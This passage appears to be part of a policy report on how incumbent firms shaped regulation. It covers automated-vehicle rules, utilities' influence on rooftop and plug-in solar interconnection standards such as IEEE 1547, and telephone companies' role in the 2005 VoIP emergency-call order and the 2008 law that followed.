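| California permits | Duties at Levels 3 to 5 | Nothing, but Level 2 stayed exempt | Companies selling Level 2, above all Tesla |
| Michigan and GM-backed bills | Who may run a driverless service | Whether cars may run without a driver | Carmakers and, in Michigan, the largest technology firms |
| UN Regulation 157 | Data recording, lane changes, emergency vehicles | Speed limit, from 60 to 130 km/h | Carmakers ready to sell Level 3 |
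| Emergency braking | Required performance | Deadline, if NHTSA adopts its proposal | Carmakers as a group |
| US rules for driverless cars | A competency standard, still only promised | Brake pedals, as proposed | Developers of purpose-built robotaxis |

A law whose wording favored a firm did not always give it an advantage in the market. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024. Waymo, which had opposed GM's bills, began carrying passengers in Atlanta through Uber's app in June 2025. Robotaxi firms such as Zoox also have more to gain from the end of the brake-pedal rule than established carmakers, which mostly sell cars for people to drive.

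The established carmakers gained most clearly from the dispute over braking, where they acted together and none stood to burden a rival by supporting a tougher rule. Other road users would bear the harm. NHTSA estimates that the stronger brakes would save 360 lives a year, so two more model years without them could mean roughly 720 additional deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their brakes before the deadline, as they did under the 2016 pledge.

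## Rooftop solar: how utilities shaped the rules for connecting to the grid

Electric utilities could not stop customers from buying solar panels, but they owned the wires the panels had to connect to. They also had a reason to make connecting difficult, since each kilowatt-hour a household generates is one its utility doesn't sell. In the United States, a 1978 federal law requires utilities to connect small independent power plants, but it sets no simple procedure for very small ones. *Connecting to the Grid* (Haynes and Whitaker, 2007) reports that many utilities therefore applied the procedures they already used for plants of many megawatts.

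In 2000 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal laboratory, published a study of 65 projects, from 500 watts to 26 megawatts, that had tried to connect to the grid. All but seven of the owners met at least one significant barrier, and 16 gave up on connecting. These case studies suggest that the complaints had some basis, though they can't show how common such barriers were.

### What can go wrong

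An inverter connects solar panels to the house wiring and converts their direct current into the alternating current of the grid. If a fallen tree cuts a street off from the grid while the sun is shining, panels that keep running can create an "island", a stretch of line that stays live without power from the utility. A line worker who assumes it is dead could get a fatal shock. The voltage may also drift far enough to damage appliances. Many lines have automatic switches that reconnect shortly after a fault, which can damage equipment if the island is out of sync with the rest of the grid.

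An island lasts only if the panels' output closely matches the street's use. If the panels supply 20 kilowatts to homes that need 60, the voltage collapses and the inverters shut off. Manufacturers also design inverters to break up islands. Many keep their methods secret, but in one common method, when the frequency changes slightly, the inverter pushes it further in the same direction. The push has almost no effect on a working grid, but on an island it grows until the inverter shuts down.

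Panels can also disturb the voltage. It normally falls along a line with distance from the substation, but it rises where panels send power back. A passing cloud can cut a system's output by almost its full capacity within seconds, and the repeated swings wear out the utility's voltage equipment. Inverters can counteract much of this by adjusting their reactive power, which raises or lowers the voltage without delivering energy.

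The most serious danger to the grid as a whole is that thousands of inverters may shut off at once. Germany used to require small generators to disconnect if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to 50.2 Hz. Engineers realized late that the country had enough solar panels for this to cause a blackout, and Germany had to modify more than 200,000 installed systems. The danger comes partly from the requirement that inverters shut off to prevent islands. An inverter that shuts off at the slightest disturbance is safest for line workers, but it also removes power when the grid may need it.

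### Writing the first national standard

By the late 1990s, makers of small generators were complaining that utilities set needlessly strict requirements that varied from one company to the next. Partly at the manufacturers' urging, the US Department of Energy paid for work on a national standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes standards, formed a working group in 1999 and adopted the standard, IEEE 1547, in 2003.

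*Revision of IEEE Standard 1547* (Walling, 2016) is the fullest account of the drafting. Walling belonged to the inner group that wrote the text and had earlier managed a research consortium for utilities. The rural electric cooperatives' national association published the article, so it may be more favorable to utilities than a manufacturer's account.

The working group had more than 350 members, and NREL's employees and consultants held the main leadership positions, so utilities did not run the process. NREL was not neutral either, since its purpose is to advance renewable energy. In June 2000 the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, published a study listing 29 issues with connecting small generators. Manufacturers used the list as evidence that utilities were putting up barriers. Walling says most utilities were cautious because they had never had generators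 on lines designed to carry power one way.

The two sides spent most of the first several meetings explaining their concerns to each other. The final text was a compromise of about nine pages, vague in places. It covered generators of up to 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. These had to shut off within two seconds if they were powering a section cut off from the rest of the grid, disconnect promptly even in moderate disturbances, and stay off for several minutes after the grid recovered.

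The rural cooperatives won an exception in the final negotiations. Jay Morrison, a member of their association's regulatory staff, played a key role in adding a footnote that reads "Additional technical requirements and/or tests may be necessary for some limited situations." The exception had an engineering justification because cooperatives often have unusual lines. But the standard was meant to stop utilities from adding requirements, and the footnote let them do so without defining the "limited situations".

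Utilities also had considerable power in the final vote. According to Coddington, Margolis and Aabakken (2008), in *Utility-Interconnected Photovoltaic Systems*, utility representatives were 34% of the 230 people who voted, or about 78. Walling describes IEEE's rules in 2016 as requiring 75% approval. If the same threshold applied in 2003 and nobody abstained, 58 votes against would have defeated the standard. Utilities could therefore have blocked it if enough of them objected, but they could not have passed one alone.

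The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required state regulators to consider basing their connection rules on IEEE 1547, and many states adopted it. The voluntary standard thereby limited what utilities and regulators could demand.

### A ban that utilities did not ask for

The 2003 standard prohibited small generators from actively regulating voltage. This looks like a typical restriction by an incumbent, since it stopped solar inverters from doing something useful for the grid, but Walling gives a quite different account of the rule's origin.

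For much of the drafting, the text allowed a generator to help regulate voltage if the utility agreed. A vocal group of members objected to any clause that left utilities a choice, because they expected utilities to abuse it. Deregulation was popular at the time, and some participants from regulatory bodies insisted that utilities should have no discretion at all. But inverters that adjust voltage without coordination can work against each other and against the utility's own equipment. Since the group could not accept coordination by the utility, the final drafts banned generators from regulating voltage.

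The ban later stopped utilities and solar developers from using the function even when both wanted it. Many people also misread it as requiring inverters to supply no reactive power at all. Distrust of utilities thus made the standard stricter for solar owners. Walling is only one witness and has ties to utilities, but the account fits the text, because a utility that wanted control would have preferred the earlier draft.

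Few members of the original group expected solar panels to matter much. They were thinking mainly of engine-driven generators, and fuel cells were the fashionable new technology. IEEE disbanded the group after 2003 and renewed the standard unchanged in 2008. By January 2016, solar power was at times meeting up to 77% of demand on the Hawaiian island of Kauai.

### The 2018 revision

Pressure for a revision came largely from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the high-voltage grid but has no authority over local lines. In 2013 it called for small generators to stay connected, or "ride through", during a much wider range of disturbances. One simulation with solar and other small generators supplying 20% of demand had produced a blackout across the western United States when they shut off quickly, but not when they stayed on. An amendment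 in 2014 allowed generators to ride through disturbances and regulate voltage but did not require these capabilities. NERC considered this insufficient, and a new working group began a full revision that April.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body with many utility members, played a role in this group somewhat like NREL's in the first. According to EPRI Journal's *How a Revised National Standard for Distributed Energy Resources*, its staff led the expert groups on voltage control, ride-through and communications, and helped resolve more than 1,500 comments. EPRI describes itself as independent and says it does not lobby for a particular viewpoint. Leading three important groups still gave it more direct influence than a utility gets by voting.

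IEEE published the new edition in April 2018. It was 136 pages long with its annexes.

| Matter | 2003 edition | 2018 edition | Who decides under the 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of generator | Up to 10 megavolt-amperes | Any size on the local network | Not a choice |
| Accidental island | Shut off within 2 seconds | The same | Owner and utility may agree on 5 seconds |
| Grid disturbance | Disconnect promptly | Stay on through defined disturbances | State regulator chooses the level |
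| Voltage regulation | Prohibited | Inverter must be capable of it | Mainly the utility, within state rules |
| Separate disconnect switch | Depends on the utility's practice | Utility may require one | Utility |

According to Walling's *Revision of IEEE Standard 1547* (2017), the last article in the same series, the revised text explicitly gives utilities "considerable discretion" over how to use the inverters' functions. But utilities did not get everything they wanted, including on where the requirements apply. They usually prefer the point where the customer's wiring meets the grid, while makers of small inverters prefer the inverter itself, which is easier to certify in a factory. The working group chose the grid connection for large plants and the inverter for most household systems.

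The choice of ride-through level went to regulators because utilities and grid operators often disagree about it. IREC's *Decision Options Matrix for IEEE 1547-2018 Adoption*, a guide from a nonprofit that promotes renewable energy, explains that what local utilities want can conflict with the reliability of the wider system. During a disturbance, a local utility may want solar systems to stop supplying power to protect its line workers, while the operator of the high-voltage grid wants them to continue. The 2018 edition of the standard eases this conflict with a mode in which an inverter briefly stops supplying power, then resumes within 0.4 seconds of the voltage recovering.

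This safeguard against utilities is weaker for some customers. State commissions regulate investor-owned utilities, but the standard allows the "authority" that makes the choice to be a city or a cooperative's own board of directors (Narang, Ingram and colleagues, 2020, *Clause-by-Clause Summary of Requirements in IEEE Standard 1547-2018*). A cooperative that wants a particular setting may therefore be able to approve it itself.

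### How much was safety and how much was control

The two-second limit on islands, the rule that most directly protects line workers, was the same in 2003 and 2018, so their safety explains little of the revision. Grid stability explains the ride-through requirement well, especially since the strongest demand for it came from NERC, which sells no electricity.

Critics objected that widespread shutdowns of small generators had never happened in the United States, and that inverters that stay on longer are more likely to create islands. EPRI Journal's reply mentions a 2016 wildfire in California, when power line faults caused large solar farms to shut off 1,200 megawatts. Those farms were on the high-voltage grid, which IEEE 1547 does not cover, so the event shows that faults can cause widespread solar shutdowns, but not that rooftop systems had caused one. A later analysis suggested that many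 small systems may have shut off in California in 2018.

The utilities' new discretion over voltage is partly about control, but someone has to coordinate the inverters on a line, and the 2003 ban had shown the problems with not letting utilities do it. Walling writes that developers had also come to accept that utilities need some technical discretion.

Customers can still lose solar output, because one inverter function cuts it when the voltage on the line is high. The function is off by default. IREC notes that customers have no control over that voltage and suggests that regulators track complaints. Regulators also have to decide whether a utility may use its customers' inverters to support the grid, and whether it should pay for them.

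Utilities' wish for control is clearest in the dispute over direct transfer trip, a communication link that lets the utility itself switch off a generator. According to pv magazine, a solar trade group says that utilities in 14 states have required the link, and that substation upgrades cost $1 million to $2.5 million and fiber-optic line costs $200,000 a mile. The group argues that inverters meeting the 2018 standard make the link unnecessary in most cases. Some utilities consulted for a report by Sandia, a US national laboratory, often said that "Utility systems must be protected by utility equipment", according to pv magazine.

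That principle concerns who owns the protection, not how well it works. Utilities can reply that they cannot easily judge inverter makers' methods because the makers keep them secret. Walling also doubts that one type of method, which detects islands by distortions in the voltage, works as well in the field as in a laboratory.

### The disconnect switch as a test

An external disconnect switch is a hand-operated switch, often within sight of the electric meter, that lets a line worker cut off a customer's solar system and lock it off. IEEE 1547 requires one only if the local utility's practice does. Because an inverter that meets the standard already shuts itself off, the switch is a fairly clean test of what a utility's extra requirement achieves.

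Coddington and colleagues, writing for NREL, argue that the switch is redundant. Without one, a solar system can hurt a line worker only if several things go wrong together:

- The inverter keeps producing power with no grid voltage.
- Its methods of detecting an island fail.
- Demand on the cut-off section happens to match the supply.
- The crew breaks its own rules, either by working on a live line without proper protection or by failing to test and ground a dead one.

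The first two failures overlap, so the list makes an accident look a little less likely than it is. An accident still requires a rare coincidence and a human mistake.

Critics also doubt that crews would use the switches. US safety rules tell workers to treat any line as live until they know it is dead. After a storm, locking off every rooftop system on a line and later switching each one back on would lengthen the outage, and driving to each house through ice or floodwater would be dangerous. When New Jersey's regulators asked several line workers if they had ever used such a switch, none said they had. The state then ruled against requiring the switches, although its utilities had argued for them.

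Line workers argue for the switch because safety rules don't protect them when people skip steps. Haynes and Whitaker describe the pressure on crews to restore power quickly, and warn that omitting a single step of isolating, testing and grounding a line can be fatal. A switch gives workers a physical gap that they can see and lock, whereas without one they have to trust the inverter's software. They would rely on that software more if hundreds of solar systems were scattered along a network.

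But Haynes and Whitaker's example of a deadly mistake is a homeowner who illegally plugs a gasoline generator into a wall socket during an outage. A switch on a neighbor's solar system doesn't protect crews from that generator, so they have to test and ground the line anyway. The switch could help most in isolating a single customer, but the utility can also do this by removing the meter.

Of the 35 states with connection rules in late 2007, 18 required the switch for all systems, eight exempted small ones and nine left the choice to utilities. The Arkansas commission refused to require the switch, although its own staff and every utility present had asked for it. Florida exempted systems of up to 10 kilowatts, but allowed a utility to insist on a switch if it paid the full cost. Florida's rule is a sensible test of motive, because a utility should be willing to buy the switch if it believes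 the switch saves lives, but not if it only wants to burden solar customers.

About a decade later, Stevens, Bissessar and Reedy, in *The Impact of Utility Discretion on Residential Solar Requirements*, found 11 states that required the switch and 13 that explicitly left the decision to utilities. In those 13 states, 66% of utilities, serving about 75% of customers, required it. The researchers estimated that the United States had spent $363 million on the switches.

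The cost estimate is preliminary and depends heavily on its assumptions. In slides for a conference, Stevens, Iman and colleagues (2019) gave $545 million instead. They surveyed 211 utilities, of which 61% required the switch, and estimated the number of household systems in each state from its solar capacity. They assumed $300 per switch, so their total implies about 1.8 million switches. They counted each utility with an unclear policy as half a requirement, and found no public information for 19% of the utilities. The share of utilities requiring a switch is therefore more reliable than the cost. They planned to test next whether the requirement reduced the number of people who bought solar panels.

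A switch costs about the same for a small system as for a large one, so requiring it adds proportionally more to the cost of a small system. This fits the theory that firms try to raise rivals' costs, and Stevens and colleagues suggest that utilities may feel threatened by rooftop solar. But Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which had more connected solar systems than any other US utility, and Sacramento's municipal utility had both dropped the requirement for smaller systems by 2007. If they had been using the switch to hold back solar, they should have kept the requirement where solar was growing fastest. Both utilities found that checking plans and tracking switches took time and money, and California was also pressing for more solar. Where solar was rare, the requirement took a utility little time or money, so utilities could have kept it out of habit and caution, without intending to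 harm solar.

### When utilities own the panels

In December 2014, Arizona's regulators allowed Arizona Public Service (APS) and Tucson Electric Power to install and own panels on customers' roofs in pilot programs. APS credited each participating household's bill $30 a month for the use of its roof. Solar installers objected to competing with a regulated monopoly that could recover its costs from all its customers.

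APS had been in a dispute with solar customers since 2013, mainly over money. It argued that households with panels paid too little toward the cost of the wires, because "net metering" gave them the full retail price for the power they sent back. A National Academies summary traces Arizona's later rules to a 2013 APS proposal. From 2016 the state moved to "net billing", which gives new solar customers a lower price that falls by 10% a year. APS could also charge a grid access fee of $0.93 per kilowatt of capacity, about $6.50 a month for a 7-kilowatt system, until regulators removed the fee in 2021.

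A utility that owned the solar panels on a customer's roof could earn a return on them instead of only losing sales. Ownership also gave the utility control of the inverter, and APS used its pilot to test inverters it could operate remotely. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547 later made similar functions standard in customer-owned inverters.

The order of events suggests that the utilities' change of business does not explain the 2018 edition. The working group first met in April 2014, eight months before the Arizona decision, and NERC had published its demand the year before. Judging by the 2007 rules and the later national pattern, Arizona also appears to have left decisions about the disconnect switch to its utilities both before and after they owned panels. Utility ownership affected who could own panels and what solar power was worth, but it had no visible effect on how safe a solar system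 had to be.

### Plug-in panels

A newer kind of solar panel plugs into an ordinary wall outlet, so people can hang one from a balcony and use its power at home without an electrician. Germany has more than 1.2 million registered plug-in systems. In most US states, however, the buyer of a small plug-in panel needs the same utility agreement as the owner of a large rooftop system.

Utah passed the first state law exempting plug-in panels from these agreements in March 2025. The law required a certificate from a recognized testing laboratory, but according to the Network for Public Health Law, Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had no standard for such products yet. The legislature left the technical details to UL, a private body with no duty to supply them. UL published a standard, UL 3700, late in 2025.

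UL's standard deals with dangers inside the home, which pv magazine's *Ensuring safety of plug-in solar* (2026) summarizes:

- **Overloaded wires.** A 1,200-watt panel on a 120-volt circuit supplies 10 amps. If the appliances on a 15-amp circuit draw 23 amps, the grid supplies only 13, so the circuit breaker doesn't trip although part of the wiring may carry 23.
- **A live plug.** Sunlight can keep the exposed blades of an unplugged panel energized, and someone may touch them.
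- **Disabled shock protection.** Outdoor outlets often have a device that cuts the power when current leaks, and current flowing the other way can stop it from working.

In public, utilities mainly raised a different danger, telling legislators that a panel could keep feeding the grid during an outage and endanger line workers (Brady, 2026, *Easy-to-use solar panels are coming, but utilities are trying to delay them*). As of March 2026, they had persuaded legislators in Arizona, Georgia, New Mexico, Washington and Wyoming to delay votes. A lawyer for Rocky Mountain Power told Wyoming legislators that, without an agreement, the company would not know where the panels were or whether anyone had certified them. Utilities have also warned that the panels could make the grid harder to balance, according to Energy Connects' *To Lower Electricity Costs, Consumers Quietly Install DIY Solar*.

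Supporters replied that the panels shut off when the grid goes down, and that utilities were protecting their sales. Ken Boyce, an engineer at UL Solutions, which tests the products, said technology can reduce the risk to utility workers and that the certification tests for it. A paper funded by the US Department of Energy found no reported safety incidents in Germany among customers who used the panels as instructed. This is weaker evidence about people who ignore the instructions, and German homes are wired differently.

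*Plug-in solar is safer but the regulations don't reflect that*, by the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE), compares plug-in solar panels with portable gasoline generators. A homeowner can buy a generator of 2,000 to 7,500 watts and run it without telling the utility. In its white paper, SACE (2026), the group asks regulators to treat the two alike if line workers' safety is the reason for the rules. The comparison is a fair challenge to the utilities' argument but an imperfect one, because a generator feeds the grid only if somebody misuses it, while a plug-in panel connects to the grid in normal use.

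An agreement with the utility is also a costly way to tell it where the panels are. Germany records this in a register, and a state could require a short notice without letting the utility refuse the connection. In some states the buyer may also need an external disconnect switch. At pv magazine's price of about $1.50 a watt, a $300 switch would add a sixth to the price of a 1,200-watt system and half to the price of a 400-watt system.

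By August 2026, ten states had passed laws for plug-in solar. Most limited systems to 1,200 watts, though Colorado allowed 1,920, and most required certification to UL 3700. Maine and Vermont required the inverter, panels, cables and mounting hardware all to meet that standard or a comparable one. Bright Saver, a nonprofit that promotes and sells plug-in kits, said no vendor had yet done so, which could leave households there with a legal right to install a product that no company could supply. In late September, *States OK balcony solar. Safety guidelines haven't caught up* (Brown, 2026) reported that some safety guidelines still lagged behind the laws.

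California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 868, which removes the need for a utility agreement for plug-in balcony solar, according to Intersolar & Energy Storage North America's *California Approves SB 868, Makes Plug-In Balcony Solar Accessible to Renters* (2026). Canary Media's *California Legislature passes balcony solar bill* notes that its rules are more restrictive than some other states'. The governor has signed it, and LAist's *California officially legalizes balcony solar, opening the market to the new technology* (2026) reports that products meeting the state's standards should go on sale in mid-2027. Canary Media's *Balcony solar bill introduced in Congress for the first time* describes a federal bill that would make state regulators consider similar rules and offer rebates.

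## Internet telephony: emergency calls, and what telephone companies asked for later

Electric utilities owned the wires that rooftop solar panels had to connect to. US telephone companies had a similar hold over firms that sold calls over the internet, because they owned the equipment that most emergency calls passed through.

Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) turns speech into data and carries it over a broadband connection. In the early 2000s the best-known entrant was Vonage, which sold VoIP to households as a replacement for an ordinary phone line. The established firms were Verizon, SBC, BellSouth and Qwest, the regional "Baby Bells" descended from AT&T's old monopoly.

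### How an emergency call goes astray

When someone dials 911 on an ordinary line, the call travels over a dedicated connection to a "selective router", a switch reserved for emergency calls. The router uses the caller's number to send the call to the right emergency center. With enhanced 911 (E911), the center also receives a callback number and, in many cases, the caller's address from a database. Telephone companies built and ran most of this network.

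Emergency call routing depends on a phone number belonging to a place. *Nuvio Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes two features of internet telephony (VoIP) that broke this link. A customer in Washington could choose an area code from anywhere in the country, and the routers that direct emergency calls could not recognize non-local numbers. Some customers could also call from any broadband connection, and the VoIP firm could not easily locate them.

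Engineers had a remedy for each problem. A VoIP firm could attach a temporary local number to the call so that the router could handle it, as mobile carriers already did, and it could ask customers to register an address and update it when they moved. But the call still had to get into the emergency network, and many VoIP firms instead sent 911 calls to an emergency center's ordinary office number. The person who answered could not see the caller's address, and at night there might be nobody to answer.

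### A voluntary promise

The first standard for VoIP emergency calls was voluntary. In December 2003 the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), which promotes the 911 system, reached an agreement with the VON Coalition, a trade group for VoIP firms. According to Government Technology's *Public-Safety and Internet Leaders Connect on 911*, the companies in the talks included Vonage, the wholesaler Level 3 and the consumer arm of AT&T, by then mainly a long-distance company. Providers whose VoIP phones looked and worked like ordinary ones would offer 911 access within three to six months and warn customers until then. They could meet the agreement's 911 requirement by connecting calls to an emergency center's ten-digit office number.

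The agreement therefore permitted the kind of routing that later failed. It was meant as the first of three stages, and the later ones would add the caller's number and location. Urgent Communications' *NENA calls 10-digit PSAP calls unacceptable* reports that many public-safety officials criticized the agreement because they thought tragedies were inevitable unless VoIP firms had to meet the same rules as telephone companies. NENA's president, Bill McMurray, replied that waiting for regulation was foolish, since mobile E911 was still incomplete a decade after the government had required it.

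In February 2005 an intruder shot the parents of Joyce John, a Houston teenager, and she could not reach 911 on the family's Vonage phone. Two weeks later NENA declared it "unacceptable" to send 911 calls from fixed VoIP phones with local numbers to ten-digit lines. McMurray acknowledged that the shooting had influenced the timing of the statement. In March three-month-old Julia Waller died in Florida after her mother, Cheryl, could not reach 911 on a Vonage phone. According to Urgent Communications' *Public safety gets its wish*, Cheryl Waller had set up the 911 service as Vonage instructed, but her 911 calls went to a sheriff's line that staff answered only in business hours. Texas and Connecticut sued Vonage over its advertising.

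### Asking rivals for the routers

Vonage already had a better system in Rhode Island, where the state owned the router and there was only one emergency center. Elsewhere it needed the telephone companies. On February 18, 2005, its chief executive, Jeffrey Citron, wrote to all four Baby Bells asking for help. Urgent Communications' *SBC nixes notion of Vonage E-911 trial* describes their answers:

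| Company | Response to Vonage by early spring 2005 |
|---|---|
| SBC | Refused a trial and offered to work through industry standards groups |
| Verizon | Offered to work on standards, but feared that the Rhode Island system could expose emergency centers to attacks |
| BellSouth | Offered to work on standards and suggested that Vonage become a licensed local carrier |
| Qwest | Ran a trial in King County, Washington, but was "just kind of stalling" afterwards, according to Vonage |

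SBC said it could not run separate tests with every VoIP firm. In *Vonage, SBC Scrap Over E911* (Haley, 2005), its spokesman said that SBC already sold 911 services to VoIP providers and that Vonage seemed to want "E911 on-the-cheap". A common standard was a reasonable request, since a fault in the emergency network could affect every caller in an area. The Qwest trial also gave some reason for caution. The appeals court later noted that the trial's system for delivering the caller's location had worked but its experimental connection to the network had failed.

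The telephone companies also had a commercial reason to wait, because reliable 911 service was among their main advantages over VoIP. Vonage's spokeswoman thought this explained their reluctance. Vonage itself had gone to court to avoid becoming a licensed carrier, a status that would have given it access to the routers along with a carrier's duties.

The talks moved faster once the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, prepared to act. Its chairman, Kevin Martin, told Congress on April 26 that he would address VoIP emergency calls in May. Verizon announced a deal with Vonage in early May, and Vonage agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on connecting to Verizon's system, according to InternetNews' *Vonage and Verizon Call up E911* (2005). InternetNews' *Vonage Strikes Two More E911 Deals* reports that SBC and BellSouth signed deals with Vonage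 on May 19, a few hours before the FCC voted. SBC had turned Vonage down less than two months earlier. The coming vote probably hastened the deals, although Vonage had been negotiating for months.

### The order of May 2005

Cheryl Waller spoke at the FCC's meeting, and the four commissioners voted unanimously to require E911 from VoIP firms. The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005) set out what firms had to do by November 28, 120 days after the order took effect:

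- send every 911 call to the emergency center for the customer's registered address, through the dedicated emergency network;
- supply that address and a number to call back, if the center could receive them;
- include 911 in the service for every customer, with no way to opt out;
- warn customers of the limits of the service and send them stickers to put on or near their equipment.

The duty to warn customers began earlier, in July. The warning stickers mattered because a VoIP phone stops working when the power or broadband connection fails, and its registered address is wrong if the customer has taken the phone elsewhere. The order did not require firms to locate callers automatically, and the FCC accepted that this was not always feasible.

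The order covered "interconnected" VoIP, meaning services that could both receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and make calls to it. It did not cover internet calls between two computers or voice features in games. Cable and telephone companies had to comply if they sold interconnected VoIP. The FCC verified compliance through each firm's own written account, but it threatened fines and orders to stop for firms that did not comply.

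The order required much less of the telephone companies. Existing rules made them open their emergency networks to "any requesting telecommunications carrier", according to the FCC's news release (2005). But the FCC had not decided whether VoIP was a telecommunications service or an "information service", which was regulated far more lightly. A VoIP firm that was not a licensed carrier therefore had to use the emergency network but had no express right to connect to it. It could negotiate with a telephone company, pay a competing carrier that already had access, or hire a specialist such as Intrado.

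Jeff Pulver, an advocate of internet telephony, complained that independent firms were at the "mercy or goodwill of their retail rivals", according to RCR Wireless News' *VoIP carriers must offer E911*. The FCC replied that telephone companies were increasingly offering access voluntarily, and it promised to watch them. Nuvio and four other VoIP firms challenged the order in court. The judges found evidence that a few telephone companies had been uncooperative, but accepted the FCC's view that cooperation was growing and made a formal duty unnecessary.

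The five firms also attacked the deadline because mobile carriers had been given years to do the same job. The court upheld the deadline in December 2006, relying partly on NENA's estimate that VoIP firms could reach most of the national emergency network in 120 days and the rest four to six months later. Judge Brett Kavanaugh would have gone further and held that the FCC could ban the sale of voice service without adequate 911 even if no firm could meet the deadline.

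### Missing the deadline

Few people involved expected full compliance by November. FCC commissioner Kathleen Abernathy said it might take 18 to 24 months to cover the whole country, according to RCR Wireless News' *VoIP hits 911 roadblock* (2005). New York became the first city with VoIP E911 in July, after what Vonage's Chris Murray called "four months of Kabuki Theater" with Verizon. The talks had been tense until the city's emergency services joined. Maureen Napolitano, who ran Verizon's 911 services, also had a complaint. She said VoIP firms had to tell Verizon where they would connect and how many lines they needed, and could not wait until November 1 to do so.

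In early November the FCC dropped its plan to make firms disconnect existing customers who lacked full E911, but it still expected them to stop marketing VoIP and accepting new customers in areas where they could not transmit 911 calls properly. Nuvio's chief executive, Jason Talley, said this looked like "protectionism" for the Baby Bells and cable companies (Mark, 2005, *VoIP Off The E911 Hook*).

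*Vonage Markets on Despite FCC E911 Order* (Mark, 2005) reports that Vonage kept selling its service. At the deadline, the company could give emergency services a phone number and a fixed address for all its roughly one million subscribers, but only 26% could get E911 that worked when they moved around. Vonage had spent more than $50 million and assigned 125 people to the work, and it asked the FCC for a waiver. It said that no complete list of the country's selective routers existed and that some emergency centers could not say which router served them.

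A letter from Vonage (2006) to the FCC the following March gives a more detailed account of what was holding up the work:

| Share of customers | State of their 911 service |
|---|---|
| 62.3% | Full E911 |
| 2.3% | Calls reached the right center, but the center could not receive the number or address |
| 6.7% | Connected to the right router, final tests unfinished |
| 8.7% | Connected, but telephone companies and contractors had not loaded the data |
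| 16.4% | Connected, but Vonage was still collecting data from telephone companies and emergency centers |
| 3.6% | No direct connection, so calls went to Vonage's own call center |

By March 2006, only 3.6% of Vonage's customers lacked a direct connection to the right router. For another quarter of customers, the delay was in collecting and loading data, much of which telephone companies and emergency centers held. A legal right to connect would therefore have solved only part of Vonage's problem by that point, although it might have let the company start earlier. These figures come from Vonage, which had good reason to blame others for the delays.

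Smaller VoIP firms faced higher costs per subscriber. Vonage's $50 million came to about $50 per subscriber, but a firm with 10,000 subscribers would have had to pay $5,000 for each one to build the same system. In *VoIP Providers Assemble e911 Pieces* (Haley, 2005), Vonage's spokeswoman, Brooke Schulz, called E911 "a very high barrier to entry for any company". A few weeks earlier she had said Vonage was big enough to afford the fees and would not raise its consumer prices. Vonage was therefore the most likely of the independent VoIP firms to gain from the fixed cost.

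Smaller firms, however, could rent the emergency-call capability from wholesalers, which in effect turned part of a fixed cost into a cost per customer. 8x8 used Level 3's wholesale service, which covered customers in 43 states, and SunRocket used Global Crossing's. SunRocket also simplified the problem by no longer selling out-of-region numbers. The US Small Business Administration objected that small VoIP firms were especially vulnerable to regulatory costs. The FCC answered that they could still sell VoIP that did not interconnect with the telephone network, but this option was little help to firms that wanted to replace people's phone service.

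Vonage proposed a cheaper design for everyone. According to InternetNews' *IP E911*, it asked the FCC to create a limited number of access points where VoIP firms could hand over emergency calls as internet data, so they would not need dedicated lines to every router. The order had let firms choose how to reach the emergency network, but the network still belonged to the telephone companies.

### The law of 2008

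Congress took three years to give VoIP firms the same access to the emergency network as mobile carriers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *IP-Enabled Voice Communications and Public Safety Act of 2005* would have done so. It would also have softened the FCC's deadline by letting firms keep their existing customers and apply for waivers of up to a year for new ones. The Congressional Budget Office expected that providing this access would cost network owners very little, because the large ones already had most of the equipment and could charge for its use.

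The bill did not become law, but the U.S. Congress enacted its access right in the *New and Emerging Technologies 911 Improvement Act of 2008* (2008). The act required anyone who owned or controlled the necessary parts of the 911 network to open them to VoIP firms, for emergency calls only, on the same rates and terms as mobile carriers. It also gave VoIP firms the protection from lawsuits that other phone companies had, which the FCC had declined to give them. In return, the act made the 2005 requirements a statutory duty and let states charge VoIP customers 911 fees no higher than those on other phones.

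The final law did not include the waivers. VoIP firms had wanted up to a year to connect new customers to 911, according to American City & County's *New law clears the way for VoIP calls to 911*. The article credits the International Association of Fire Chiefs and other groups with four years of lobbying for the law. The new rules were stricter for the telephone companies, which had to share, and left VoIP firms with the same duty as before but a better chance of fulfilling it.

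Automatic location took much longer. The FCC promised rules on it in 2005 but adopted them in 2019, after Congress passed another law. From January 2022, the rules required VoIP services that customers use on the move to supply the caller's location automatically where technically feasible.

### Who made the rule stricter

The timing suggests that the failed calls and the emergency services were the main reasons for the FCC's 911 order. In 2004 the FCC asked for comments on whether 911 duties should apply to internet services, but it was reluctant to regulate a young industry. That November it blocked states from regulating VoIP and put no rules of its own in their place. The Houston shooting happened in February 2005, NENA reversed its position two weeks later, and the FCC issued its order in May. The court and the FCC both cited failed emergency calls as the reason for the urgency.

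A change of leadership probably mattered too. In March 2005 Martin replaced Michael Powell, who had favored leaving VoIP alone, and the order was the first major action under Martin. Michael Copps, a Democratic commissioner, had already criticized the November decision as "pre-emption without policy". The FCC might have acted within a year or two without the deaths, but probably not with a 120-day deadline.

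The telephone companies wanted much the same outcome. eWeek's *VOIP Panel Seeks Standard* reports that at a conference in Washington, Verizon's David Young called for every VoIP provider to support E911, and Vonage's Murray agreed. It also quotes BellSouth's Eric Schwartz as saying there that "the burden of regulation should fall equally on all participants". A rule that burdened VoIP firms suited companies that had met the same duty for years. But their support for the rule is weak evidence that they caused it, and bereaved families, NENA and state attorneys general were also pressing the FCC for it.

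In Yandle's terms, the telephone companies were the bootleggers and the emergency services the Baptists, but the two groups disagreed about access to the routers. Fire chiefs campaigned for a law to open the routers to VoIP firms, while SBC had refused Vonage's request for access and BellSouth had told Vonage to become a carrier first. The telephone companies' interest is therefore easier to see in the lack of a duty to provide access than in the 911 requirement itself. But the FCC also had its own reason for not imposing that duty, because the existing duty covered only carriers and the FCC was not ready to say whether VoIP firms were carriers.

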